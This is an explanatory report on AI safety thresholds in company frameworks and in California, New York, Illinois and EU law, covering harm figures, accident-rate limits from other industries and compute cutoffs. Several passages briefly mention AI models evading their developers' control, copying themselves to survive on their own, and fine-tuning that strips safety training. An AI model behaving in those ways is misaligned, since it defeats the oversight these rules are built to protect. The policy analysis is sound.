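Even without common evidence, common wording lets outsiders compare companies and gives regulators something to refer to. OpenAI has proposed going further, with shared thresholds that no leading developer would pass without proving that its safeguards were adequate. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI considers perplexity the closest available measure of a model's "IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between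 ten equally likely options. Perplexity would be a convenient common scale, but OpenAI accepts that measures of intelligence don't guarantee that people can control a model. Companies would still need evidence of which safeguards are needed at which perplexity values.

### Two outside assessments

In September 2024, Kasirzadeh analysed the first version of Anthropic's policy as a measuring instrument. The policy used things people can observe, such as test scores, to estimate the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. Such an instrument should be valid, meaning it tracks the risk, and reliable, meaning different evaluators would reach the same result.

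One of her six criticisms was that Anthropic had not rigorously justified its quantitative thresholds, by which she meant the numbers of deaths and dollars that defined a catastrophe, not levels of ability. These numbers still affect how companies treat abilities, because a company that counts only larger disasters will worry about fewer abilities. She also warned that companies could use unjustified figures to make their systems seem less risky. Anthropic's current policy avoids the issue by using "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a general figure.

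Kasirzadeh also recommended a larger safety buffer. Two weeks after her article appeared, Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because the company could not measure it, and a larger buffer would have had the same problem.

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks in December 2025. They derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped them into four equally weighted areas, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion. A score of 25% means that a framework partly addresses the criterion with limited information. The table shows selected companies' overall scores and their scores for risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes thresholds.

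| | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 51% | 28% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that it will accept. Frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a method for measuring them. If a company stated the highest chance of a given harm that it would accept, others could check whether models just below its capability threshold stay within that limit. Without a stated tolerance, they can't tell whether the threshold is too high.

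The researchers scored only what companies promised in their frameworks, so a careful company with a vague framework could score below a careless one with a detailed framework. They also assessed whether each commitment was present, but not its quality. They acknowledge that a company could score well with capability thresholds set too high to catch dangerous models. The study is therefore evidence that companies have not explained their thresholds, but it can't show that the thresholds are wrong.

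The scoring also involved judgement, although several researchers reviewed each score and published their reasons. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means little, because raising three of OpenAI's 65 scores from 25% to 50% would reverse their order if all criteria had equal weight. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic's scores are for the version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

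Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could nearly triple the median score by adopting their competitors' best existing commitments. This would probably improve some practices, particularly in governance, where companies can easily copy each other's arrangements for audits or a risk officer. But a company that copied a competitor's well-written threshold would score higher without learning anything about its own models.

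### What prompted the revisions

Companies respond to such criticism by describing their thresholds as early estimates that they apply cautiously and revise as they learn more. Anthropic, for example, applied its biological safeguards before it was sure it needed them, and OpenAI restricted Astra on preliminary evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before release.

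It is less clear that better testing has driven the revisions. Anthropic publishes reasons for its changes, which makes it possible to check.

| Date | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Time limit between tests raised from three months to six | Teams had to rush their tests |
| October 2024 | Sixfold buffer dropped | Nobody could predict buffers with confidence |
| October 2024 | An AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more tests instead of stronger safeguards | The level first chosen did not call for those safeguards |
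| February 2026 | Strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Test results were ambiguous, and one company could not meet the requirements alone |
| July 2026 | Threshold for faster research redefined | The idea was hard to turn into a measurement |

Only the change to the self-copying threshold reflects a new view of how dangerous a given level of ability is. Anthropic explained that it had originally chosen that level to have some threshold while it learned more about the threat, and it replaced this provisional threshold within about a year. The other changes followed from testing difficulties or competition. None of the reasons given for any of the changes includes a measurement showing where danger begins.

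The February 2026 rewrite was the most controversial. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi replies that the new policy is a plan, not a set of commitments, so it depends on trusting the company. Anthropic's argument could justify responding differently when a model crosses a threshold, but it doesn't help determine where the threshold should be.

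OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023. In August 2026, the company announced that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building, but two weeks later it was still applying the framework's Critical threshold to Astra.

Other companies have changed their thresholds without explaining why. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI gave no reason for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether it found the thresholds faulty or did not want to be bound by them.

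## Death tolls, dollar sums and accident rates used as limits for AI

The capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks describe what a model can do, but few companies have stated how much harm they would accept. Some lawmakers and researchers have put numbers on the harm itself. They either define a catastrophe by a death toll and a sum of money, or limit how often an accident may happen.

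### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

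In July 2025 the bill's threshold was more than 100 victims, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). By September it was 50. In a second analysis that month, the committee listed 13 ways the bill had become narrower, such as a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The list did not include the lower threshold, which made the bill broader.

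The committee explained its choice of the three kinds of conduct but gave no comparable reason for the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Each kind of conduct involves something that would have required expert knowledge before such models existed, and an expert group advising the state had recommended focusing on risks that go beyond those of earlier technologies.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the state's RAISE Act originally covered harm to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. In March 2026 New York replaced this with California's definition, which appears almost word for word in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois then enacted a virtually identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A separate bill in the Illinois General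 Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, uses a threshold of 100 people.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a proposal by researchers for grading companies' frameworks from A to F, uses much larger figures. It defines catastrophic risks as those that could cause 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs.

| Text | People | Money | Reason or source for the figures |
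|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | None in the committee's analysis |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | None stated |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Copied from California |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Nearly the same wording as California and New York |
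| Grading rubric | 10,000 dead | $100 billion | Similar to others' definitions, but "somewhat arbitrary" |

The rubric is the most candid of these texts, but one of the definitions it cites for support comes from Anthropic's first safety policy, which Kasirzadeh had criticised for not justifying its figures.

Because the three states agree, a company can use one definition in all of them. This makes the figure of 50 a useful convention, but its adoption by three legislatures doesn't show that each of them examined it. The figure also matters less in New York than it once did. The original act prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the amended act mainly requires disclosure and reporting, and a rough figure is easier to defend for that purpose.

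The dollar threshold and the number of victims are only loosely connected. The July draft and the rubric both treat $10 million in damage as equivalent to one victim. When California halved the number of victims and kept the dollar threshold the same, the ratio doubled to $20 million per victim. Nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that anyone intended the change in the ratio.

A threshold's wording can matter as much as its number. If a model helped with ten attacks that each killed 40 people, the total would be 400 deaths, but no single incident would pass 50. The July draft also counted harm from a single "scheme, or course of conduct", so it could have covered a coordinated series of attacks.

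California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but this review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk". New York's regulator may recommend changes to any part of that state's act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

None of these definitions sets a minimum probability for the harm. Two companies could agree that their models might help someone kill 60 people but disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance of that is "material".

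### Accident rates in other industries

Regulators of older technologies often do set a numerical limit on the probability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung reviewed such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The table combines two of their examples with a limit that US agencies have often used for toxic chemicals.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight hour |
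| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below one in a million |
| US toxic chemicals | Cancer caused by lifetime exposure | One in a million per lifetime |

When a risk falls between the two British nuclear limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" by adding safety measures until the cost of any more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

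One in a million appears twice in the table, as a yearly risk in the nuclear figure and a lifetime risk in the chemical one. A yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about 70 in a million over a 70-year life, so the nuclear figure permits about 70 times as much risk, though it counts deaths and the chemical figure counts cancers.

According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators have mainly chosen such limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, by weighing costs against benefits, or by copying other industries. Most appear to have copied, which may be why many allow each individual the same yearly risk of death, one in a million. They agree far less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the yearly probability they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

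The British safety regulator HSE has warned against copying the exact values. It noted that other industries were adopting its approach to nuclear risk, but said the same limits need not apply to every risk, because people accept some hazards more readily than others.

### How one in a million became a standard

Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traced the chemical limit to its source. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, inspectors found traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller in cranberries, and the US health secretary advised people not to buy them. He then asked the National Cancer Institute to help establish which amounts of such substances were safe. The number spread in several steps:

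1. In 1961 two of the institute's scientists, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, published a method for deciding how many animals a safety test needs. They had to define "safe" first, so for the sake of discussion they assumed a cancer risk of one in 100 million. Asked later how he chose it, Mantel said, "We just pulled it out of a hat."
2. In 1973 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed using that figure in rules on testing meat for residues of cancer-causing animal drugs.
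3. By the final rule in 1977, the FDA had changed it to one in a million, a hundred times as much risk. It called this level "essentially zero", meaning that officials need not consider a smaller risk any further. It also stated that the figure did not define an acceptable level of residues.
4. Other agencies then applied one in a million to pesticides and hazardous waste sites, and many officials treated it as the most risk they could accept.

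In the last step, the number became a target for cleaning up waste sites. The FDA had used it to decide which risks to ignore, and a risk above it might still have been acceptable after a closer look. Kelly compares the change to deciding that a car moving at less than one mile per hour is practically standing still, and then making one mile per hour the speed limit.

About one person in three develops cancer anyway. If a million people were exposed at exactly this level, the expected number of cases would rise from about 333,333 to 333,334.

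Kelly called federal agencies, former heads of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), environmental groups and law firms. None of the officials whose agencies used the one-in-a-million figure knew its basis. One person thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another said it "sounded like such a nice phrase". A former FDA lawyer believed that people had repeated the number until it seemed to be firm policy.

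Like 10^26, the chemical limit appeared as an example before it became a legal threshold. Its origin is better documented, since the FDA cited the 1961 article and Mantel described his own choice. Kelly's argument that the limit was too strict is less well supported. She writes that it had cost billions of dollars but doesn't compare the cost with the number of cancers prevented, so the limit may have been reasonable even though it was arbitrary.

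In practice, regulators often accepted more risk. Kelly cites a study of 132 federal decisions that put the tolerated risk at about one in 10,000. In 1990 the EPA adopted a range from one in 10,000 to one in a million in its rules for waste sites, with the stricter end as a "point of departure" for discussion.

### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI companies set limits of the same general kind. For example, a company might require that the chance of criminals using a system to cause X amount of damage not rise by more than Y percentage points. They leave X and Y open, and propose using the limit to help set capability thresholds. A company would choose the limit, map the ways a model's abilities could lead to harm, and find the level of ability at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit.

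Suppose the limit is an extra one-in-10,000 chance per year of a biological attack, and the company estimates that five groups a year will attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 50,000. If there are really 50 such groups, the maximum falls to one in 500,000. Outsiders can use the calculation to see which assumption matters, but not to find out how many groups there are.

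A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company treat hacking and biological weapons equally strictly. A company that sets its limit in advance can't decide after seeing an estimate that the risk was acceptable, but it can still produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, instead of asking each assessor about the whole attack. Because risk estimates for AI are so unreliable, they want these limits to inform decisions but not determine them.

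Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) take a broader view of harm in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Their November 2024 draft covered only malicious uses of a model. After workshops with people from companies, universities, government and civil society, they added harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination. A definition based on a single incident would probably miss such harms. They recommend margins of safety to allow for estimation errors, and "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of caution. They give guidance on setting thresholds but do not draw explicit red lines.

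### Missing data and a missing unit

Engineers check the aviation limit by combining the measurable failure rates of parts, because nobody can watch one aircraft for a billion hours. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which meets the limit. The Frontier Model Forum points out that AI developers lack such historical data and would also have to model complicated interactions between the technology and society. An attacker blocked by one safeguard will try another method, so a measured failure rate may not hold a year later.

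A good record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If no catastrophe has happened in *n* years of operation, the yearly probability could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence, if the probability is constant). Ten models that each run for three years without a catastrophe provide 30 model-years, which rules out only a yearly risk above about 10%. Showing that the yearly risk is below one in a million would take about three million model-years without a catastrophe.

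AI also has no agreed equivalent of the flight hour. Most flight hours carry broadly similar dangers, but the danger of an hour with a chatbot depends on whether the user wants a recipe or is trying to make a nerve agent. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit companies' planning, but they note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so the harm could occur after the period ends.

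To see how much the unit matters, suppose a regulator accepts a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from a typical company, which releases one new model a year and has a million users. For that company, the same limit can be written per year, per model or per user. The regulator then applies all three versions to two other companies.

The large company has 200 million users and replaces its model every three months. Each model has a 0.4-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe while in use. The small company has 1,000 users and replaces its model once a year. Each of its models has a 0.1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe while in use.

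| Limit | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 per year | 1.6 in 100,000: fails | 0.1 in 100,000: passes |
| One in 100,000 per model | 0.4 in 100,000: passes | 0.1 in 100,000: passes |
| One in 100 billion per user per year | One in 12.5 trillion: passes | One in a billion: fails |

The large company's system exceeds the yearly limit but meets the limits per model and per user. A limit per model lets a company take more risk by releasing models more often. A limit per user lets the total risk grow with the number of users, and it penalises the small company even though its yearly risk is a sixteenth of the large one's. A regulator who borrowed aviation's figure of one in a billion would first have to choose a unit, and that choice could affect the result more than the figure itself.

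Regulators must also decide what to compare a model with. If they count only the risk it adds beyond that of existing systems, each company can argue that its competitors' models are already just as dangerous. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

### The case for a limit without proof

No experiment can show that 50 deaths is the right definition of a catastrophe, or that one in a million is the right amount of risk. As some participants at the OECD's 2024 meeting said, tolerance of risk is a matter of values. Kelly reports a consensus that the people exposed to a risk, or the health officials who represent them, should decide how much of it is acceptable. On this view, SB 53 should not be criticised because nobody validated the number 50. It would be fairer to criticise it because the public cannot see why legislators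 chose 50 over 100.

Explaining how a limit was set lets others dispute the reasoning. Shipping regulators, for example, used airline revenue to estimate aviation's economic benefit per death, then applied that ratio to ships. They chose aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. Because the regulators had explained this method, Koessler and colleagues were able to object that revenue would be a poor measure of AI's value, since many benefits, such as scientific discoveries, may never appear in it.

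Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits for AI, and the Frontier Model Forum calls for a discussion among those involved at each stage of an AI system's life, such as developers, regulators and the companies that deploy it. If regulators also want to hear from the public, an invitation to comment may not be enough. The FDA asked the public whether one in a million was a suitable level for "essentially zero" risk, and its proposed rules received two comments. Most of the people the number later affected worked in other industries or lived near waste sites, and had no reason to read a notice about drug residues in meat.

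## How laws copy a compute threshold and what happens as it ages

New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of a catastrophe almost unchanged, along with a compute threshold. All three states cover models trained with more than a set amount of compute, 10^26 operations, a figure taken from the US executive order of October 2023. That order first gave the figure legal force, and the figure remains in state law even though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

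### From a revoked order to three state laws

California's legislature copied the number first, in SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. SB 53 imposes lighter duties, which may be why he accepted it, but his objection to judging models by their size applies to both bills.

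*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, traces the compute threshold through later laws and drafts. The table adds the order, SB 1047 and an export rule.

| Text | Compute threshold | Test based on money | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | None | Revoked |
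| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed |
| AI Diffusion Framework (2025) | 10^26 | None | Abandoned |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million, for the strictest duties | Law |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million | Amended in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same as California | Law |
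| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Same as California | Law |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | 10^26 | Same as California | Discussion draft in Congress |

The wording is good evidence of copying. The executive order counted "integer or floating-point operations" (integer operations are calculations on whole numbers), and SB 53 uses the same phrase. Researchers who write about training compute usually mention only floating-point operations, so a drafter working from their papers would have been less likely to choose that phrase.

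The consequences of crossing 10^26 changed over time. Under the executive order, a company above the threshold had to report to the government. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, used the same figure to decide which models to treat as "controlled" to protect the lead of the US and its allies. A threshold that suits a reporting rule may be too low for an export restriction, because a mistake harms the developer much more. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025.

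The tests based on money changed more than the compute threshold. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act used the cost of a training run, while SB 53 uses the developer's revenue. At Heim's 2024 estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26. If the amount of computation that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the same sum would buy 2.9 × 10^26 about two years later. The earlier bills covered a model only if it exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds, so the cost test would have raised the effective compute threshold every year without new legislation. The revenue test does not have this effect. It exempts companies with little revenue from California's strictest duties however large their models are, including well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell.

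An earlier proposal, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, gave as examples of thresholds a revenue of about $100 million or yearly spending of about $1 billion on research and development or capital. It described these as figures the company had discussed internally and invited start-ups to suggest better ones. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) kept the $1 billion for research and development but, without explanation, raised the revenue figure to $500 million, the same as California's.

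### Why lawmakers copy

Companies benefit when states use the same compute threshold, as they do when states share a definition of catastrophe. A developer that sells the same model in all three states can decide once whether the model is covered. If one state moved its threshold to 2 × 10^26, that benefit would be lost, even if the new number were slightly better.

Copying also saves work. A state legislature has few specialists who could estimate how much training compute a dangerous model needs, and nobody has a rigorous method for doing so. If another state has already enacted a definition, lawyers have examined its wording and companies have begun to follow it.

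A borrowed number is also harder for opponents to attack. Anthropic borrowed figures this way in a draft federal bill that it circulated in Congress in the autumn of 2026. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of the company's federal affairs team, defending the bill's definition of a catastrophe by saying that the company had "pulled [it] directly from existing standards in California law". He was referring to the 50 victims and $1 billion in damage, not to training compute, but the same defence would work for any copied figure because it leaves another legislature to justify the number. Cimino added that it was probably time to re-evaluate the figures.

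In his reply, thezvi describes such thresholds as compromises between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and companies, which want them higher. A lawmaker can avoid reopening that dispute by copying California's number instead of proposing a new one.

When New York adopted California's language in March 2026, it gave up some protection against capable models that need little training compute of their own. The first RAISE Act covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The amendments removed that provision along with the cost test.

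Congress could take this further with a House draft that would make large developers report serious safety incidents and stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. With one national definition, companies would no longer face conflicting state rules, but states could not try different thresholds and learn from each other's results.

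### Thresholds made from other thresholds

The EU's AI Act began with one compute threshold, 10^25, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Act also places lighter duties on all "general-purpose" models, but it did not say how much training makes a model general-purpose. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines added two more numbers.

The first is 10^23 operations. A model trained with more than that is normally general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission based this figure on the act's preamble, which describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as showing significant generality. The Commission judged that training such a model typically takes about 10^23 operations.

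The usual approximation for training compute (six times the parameters times the tokens) makes it possible to check this. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 when its developer trains it on about 17 trillion tokens:

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

This is a very large amount of text for such a small model. A consultation draft in April 2025 used 10^22, which corresponds to 1.7 trillion tokens. Both figures are compatible with "a billion parameters and a large amount of data", so the stated reason allows thresholds that differ by at least a factor of ten. It also depends on the choice of a billion parameters, which is also a round number.

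The other number applies to companies that modify somebody else's model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose). Such a company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The Commission wanted to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and expected few to reach the threshold at first.

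Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and a start-up fine-tunes it with 10^22. The start-up has used about 1/3,000 of the original amount, far below the threshold of one third, so it avoids the duties. This is sensible if the start-up has taught the model to draft insurance letters. But researchers have removed models' safety training with very little computation, and such a modification would also fall far below the threshold. SB 1047 had used a similar fraction. It covered fine-tuned versions of large models if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 30% of 10^26, and cost more than $10 million.

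### How many models the thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They used a database of notable models compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They estimated how fast the total amount of computation used for AI would grow. One source suggested 3.4 times a year and the historical record suggested 6.3 times. They gave the first three times as much weight, which produced a median of (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4, or about 4.1 times a year.
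2. They assumed that 40% of this computation would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to research experiments and to running finished models.
3. They estimated the size of the largest model each year from its share of all training compute. In most past years that share had been between 10% and 50%.
4. They divided the remaining training compute among smaller models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

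They repeated the calculation with different values for the uncertain quantities to get a range.

| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Within a factor of ten of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate, April 2025 | about 30 | 2 | – |
| Median forecast, end of 2028 | 165 | 81 | 14–16 a year |
| 90% interval, end of 2028 | 103–306 | 45–148 | 6–35 a year |

The first two columns are running totals, and the last shows the number of new models each year. From April 2025 to the end of 2028, the number of models above 10^25 would grow five- to sixfold, and the number above 10^26 about 40-fold.

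Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. At a constant growth rate between those figures, there would be 56 models at the end of 2028 if both dates mean the end of the year, and 106 if they mean the beginning. Both numbers lie inside Kumar and Manning's interval. However, both forecasts extend the trends in Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

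Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the weights in the first step were subjective. The database also leaves out many models far behind the leaders, so the true totals are likely to be higher than the medians. But many of the models counted will never come under the laws. Some will be available only in China, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose.

A count of models also overstates how many companies face new duties, since a leading developer may release several large models a year. In the American states, the revenue test exempts most other developers from the strictest rules. The Center for Data Innovation objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, but if 200 models came from 20 companies, a regulator might have no trouble overseeing them.

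The forecast is a bigger problem for the European Commission's stated aim, which was for the 10^25 FLOP threshold to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If the median forecasts are right, 165 models will be above the threshold at the end of 2028, and most of them will be far behind that year's most advanced models.

### Two kinds of drift

As training budgets grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold, but better methods also allow developers to train capable models without reaching it. Suppose that each year the largest training run, starting at 10^26 operations, grows fourfold and the compute needed to reach any given level of ability halves.

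| Years after adoption | Largest training run | Compute needed to match the best model from year 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^25 |

Three years after lawmakers set a threshold of 10^26, it covers models that use only a 64th as much compute as the leading model. But it misses new models as capable as the one lawmakers had in mind, because developers can by then build them with an eighth of the compute.

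Distillation speeds up the second kind of drift. The large model's developer has already done the compute-heavy training, and the smaller model acquires much of the large model's behaviour with a fraction of the compute. Developers can also shrink a finished model by removing parts of it or storing its numbers less precisely. The law still covers a company that shrinks its own model if the original exceeded the threshold, so the bigger gap is for distilled models that other companies train.

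Thresholds on training compute also leave out the computing done to answer questions, which is much of the total for newer "reasoning" models. Two models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations both fall below a 10^26 threshold, even if one uses a thousand times as much computation on each answer and therefore solves much harder problems.

The two drifts call for opposite corrections. After three years in the example, a regulator would have to raise the threshold towards 6.4 × 10^27 to cover only the largest models, but lower it to 1.25 × 10^25 to keep covering the same level of ability, a 512-fold difference. Permission to update a threshold is therefore of little use until somebody decides what the threshold is for, which the copied definitions leave open.

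### Who can change the number

The European Commission has the strongest power in force to update a compute threshold. It can amend the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The AI Act lists more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to amend it. The Act also defines the abilities that make a model a systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so the definition changes as those models improve, even if the threshold doesn't. A company with a model above 10^25 can use this to argue that its model is well behind the most advanced ones.

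SB 1047 would have let a California agency set a new compute threshold from 2027. SB 53 has a weaker mechanism because its yearly review produces only recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. New York's regulator will also make recommendations.

By late August 2026, none of these mechanisms had changed a compute threshold. The EU's was still 10^25, and the three states' was still 10^26. California's first recommendations are not due until January 1, 2027, so it is too early to call that review a failure. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed its first reporting conditions under the executive order and kept 10^26, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

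A third approach ties the threshold to the largest model yet trained, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would let a regulator plan its staff and budget. No law in the table above uses such a rule.

Setting the threshold at one tenth of the largest model's training compute would create other problems. If the largest model used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26, and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would be covered. Once a competitor trained a model with 10^28, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and the older model would no longer be covered, though it would be no safer than before. A developer planning a model could not be sure whether the rule would still apply at release. The regulator would also need to know the size of every company's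 largest training run, including runs the company would prefer to keep secret.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would address both kinds of drift if the tests are good enough. But unlike a compute threshold, a capability rule alone would not give a government advance notice of a model.

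Any power to update a threshold can also be misused, because an official who can quickly correct an outdated threshold can also move it to target one developer. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House. Bullock found that rulemaking power was very strong in the FRONTIER Act and almost absent from Anthropic's bill. He thought Anthropic's bill was weaker overall, but allowed that limiting this power might make sense to someone who feared that a president would use it against a company he disliked.

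### The dispute over 10^25 in late 2026

Anthropic copied California's harm figures into its draft bill but not the states' compute threshold. Its June framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration and co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, criticized this choice twice. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the start of an October 17 post in which he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

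Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive published a call for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models now use about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold, and that large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean commentary that shares his suspicion of Anthropic's motives, quotes him as saying that a start-up that fine-tunes an open model of that size "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". He called the proposal an obvious case of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to hurt its rivals.

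He was referring to the draft bill, which Politico had made public on October 16. In *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the bill represents the ideas in the June framework. The framework is therefore the best evidence of whom Anthropic wants to regulate. Its second condition is that a developer must also have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, also describes the rules as applying only to the largest developers.

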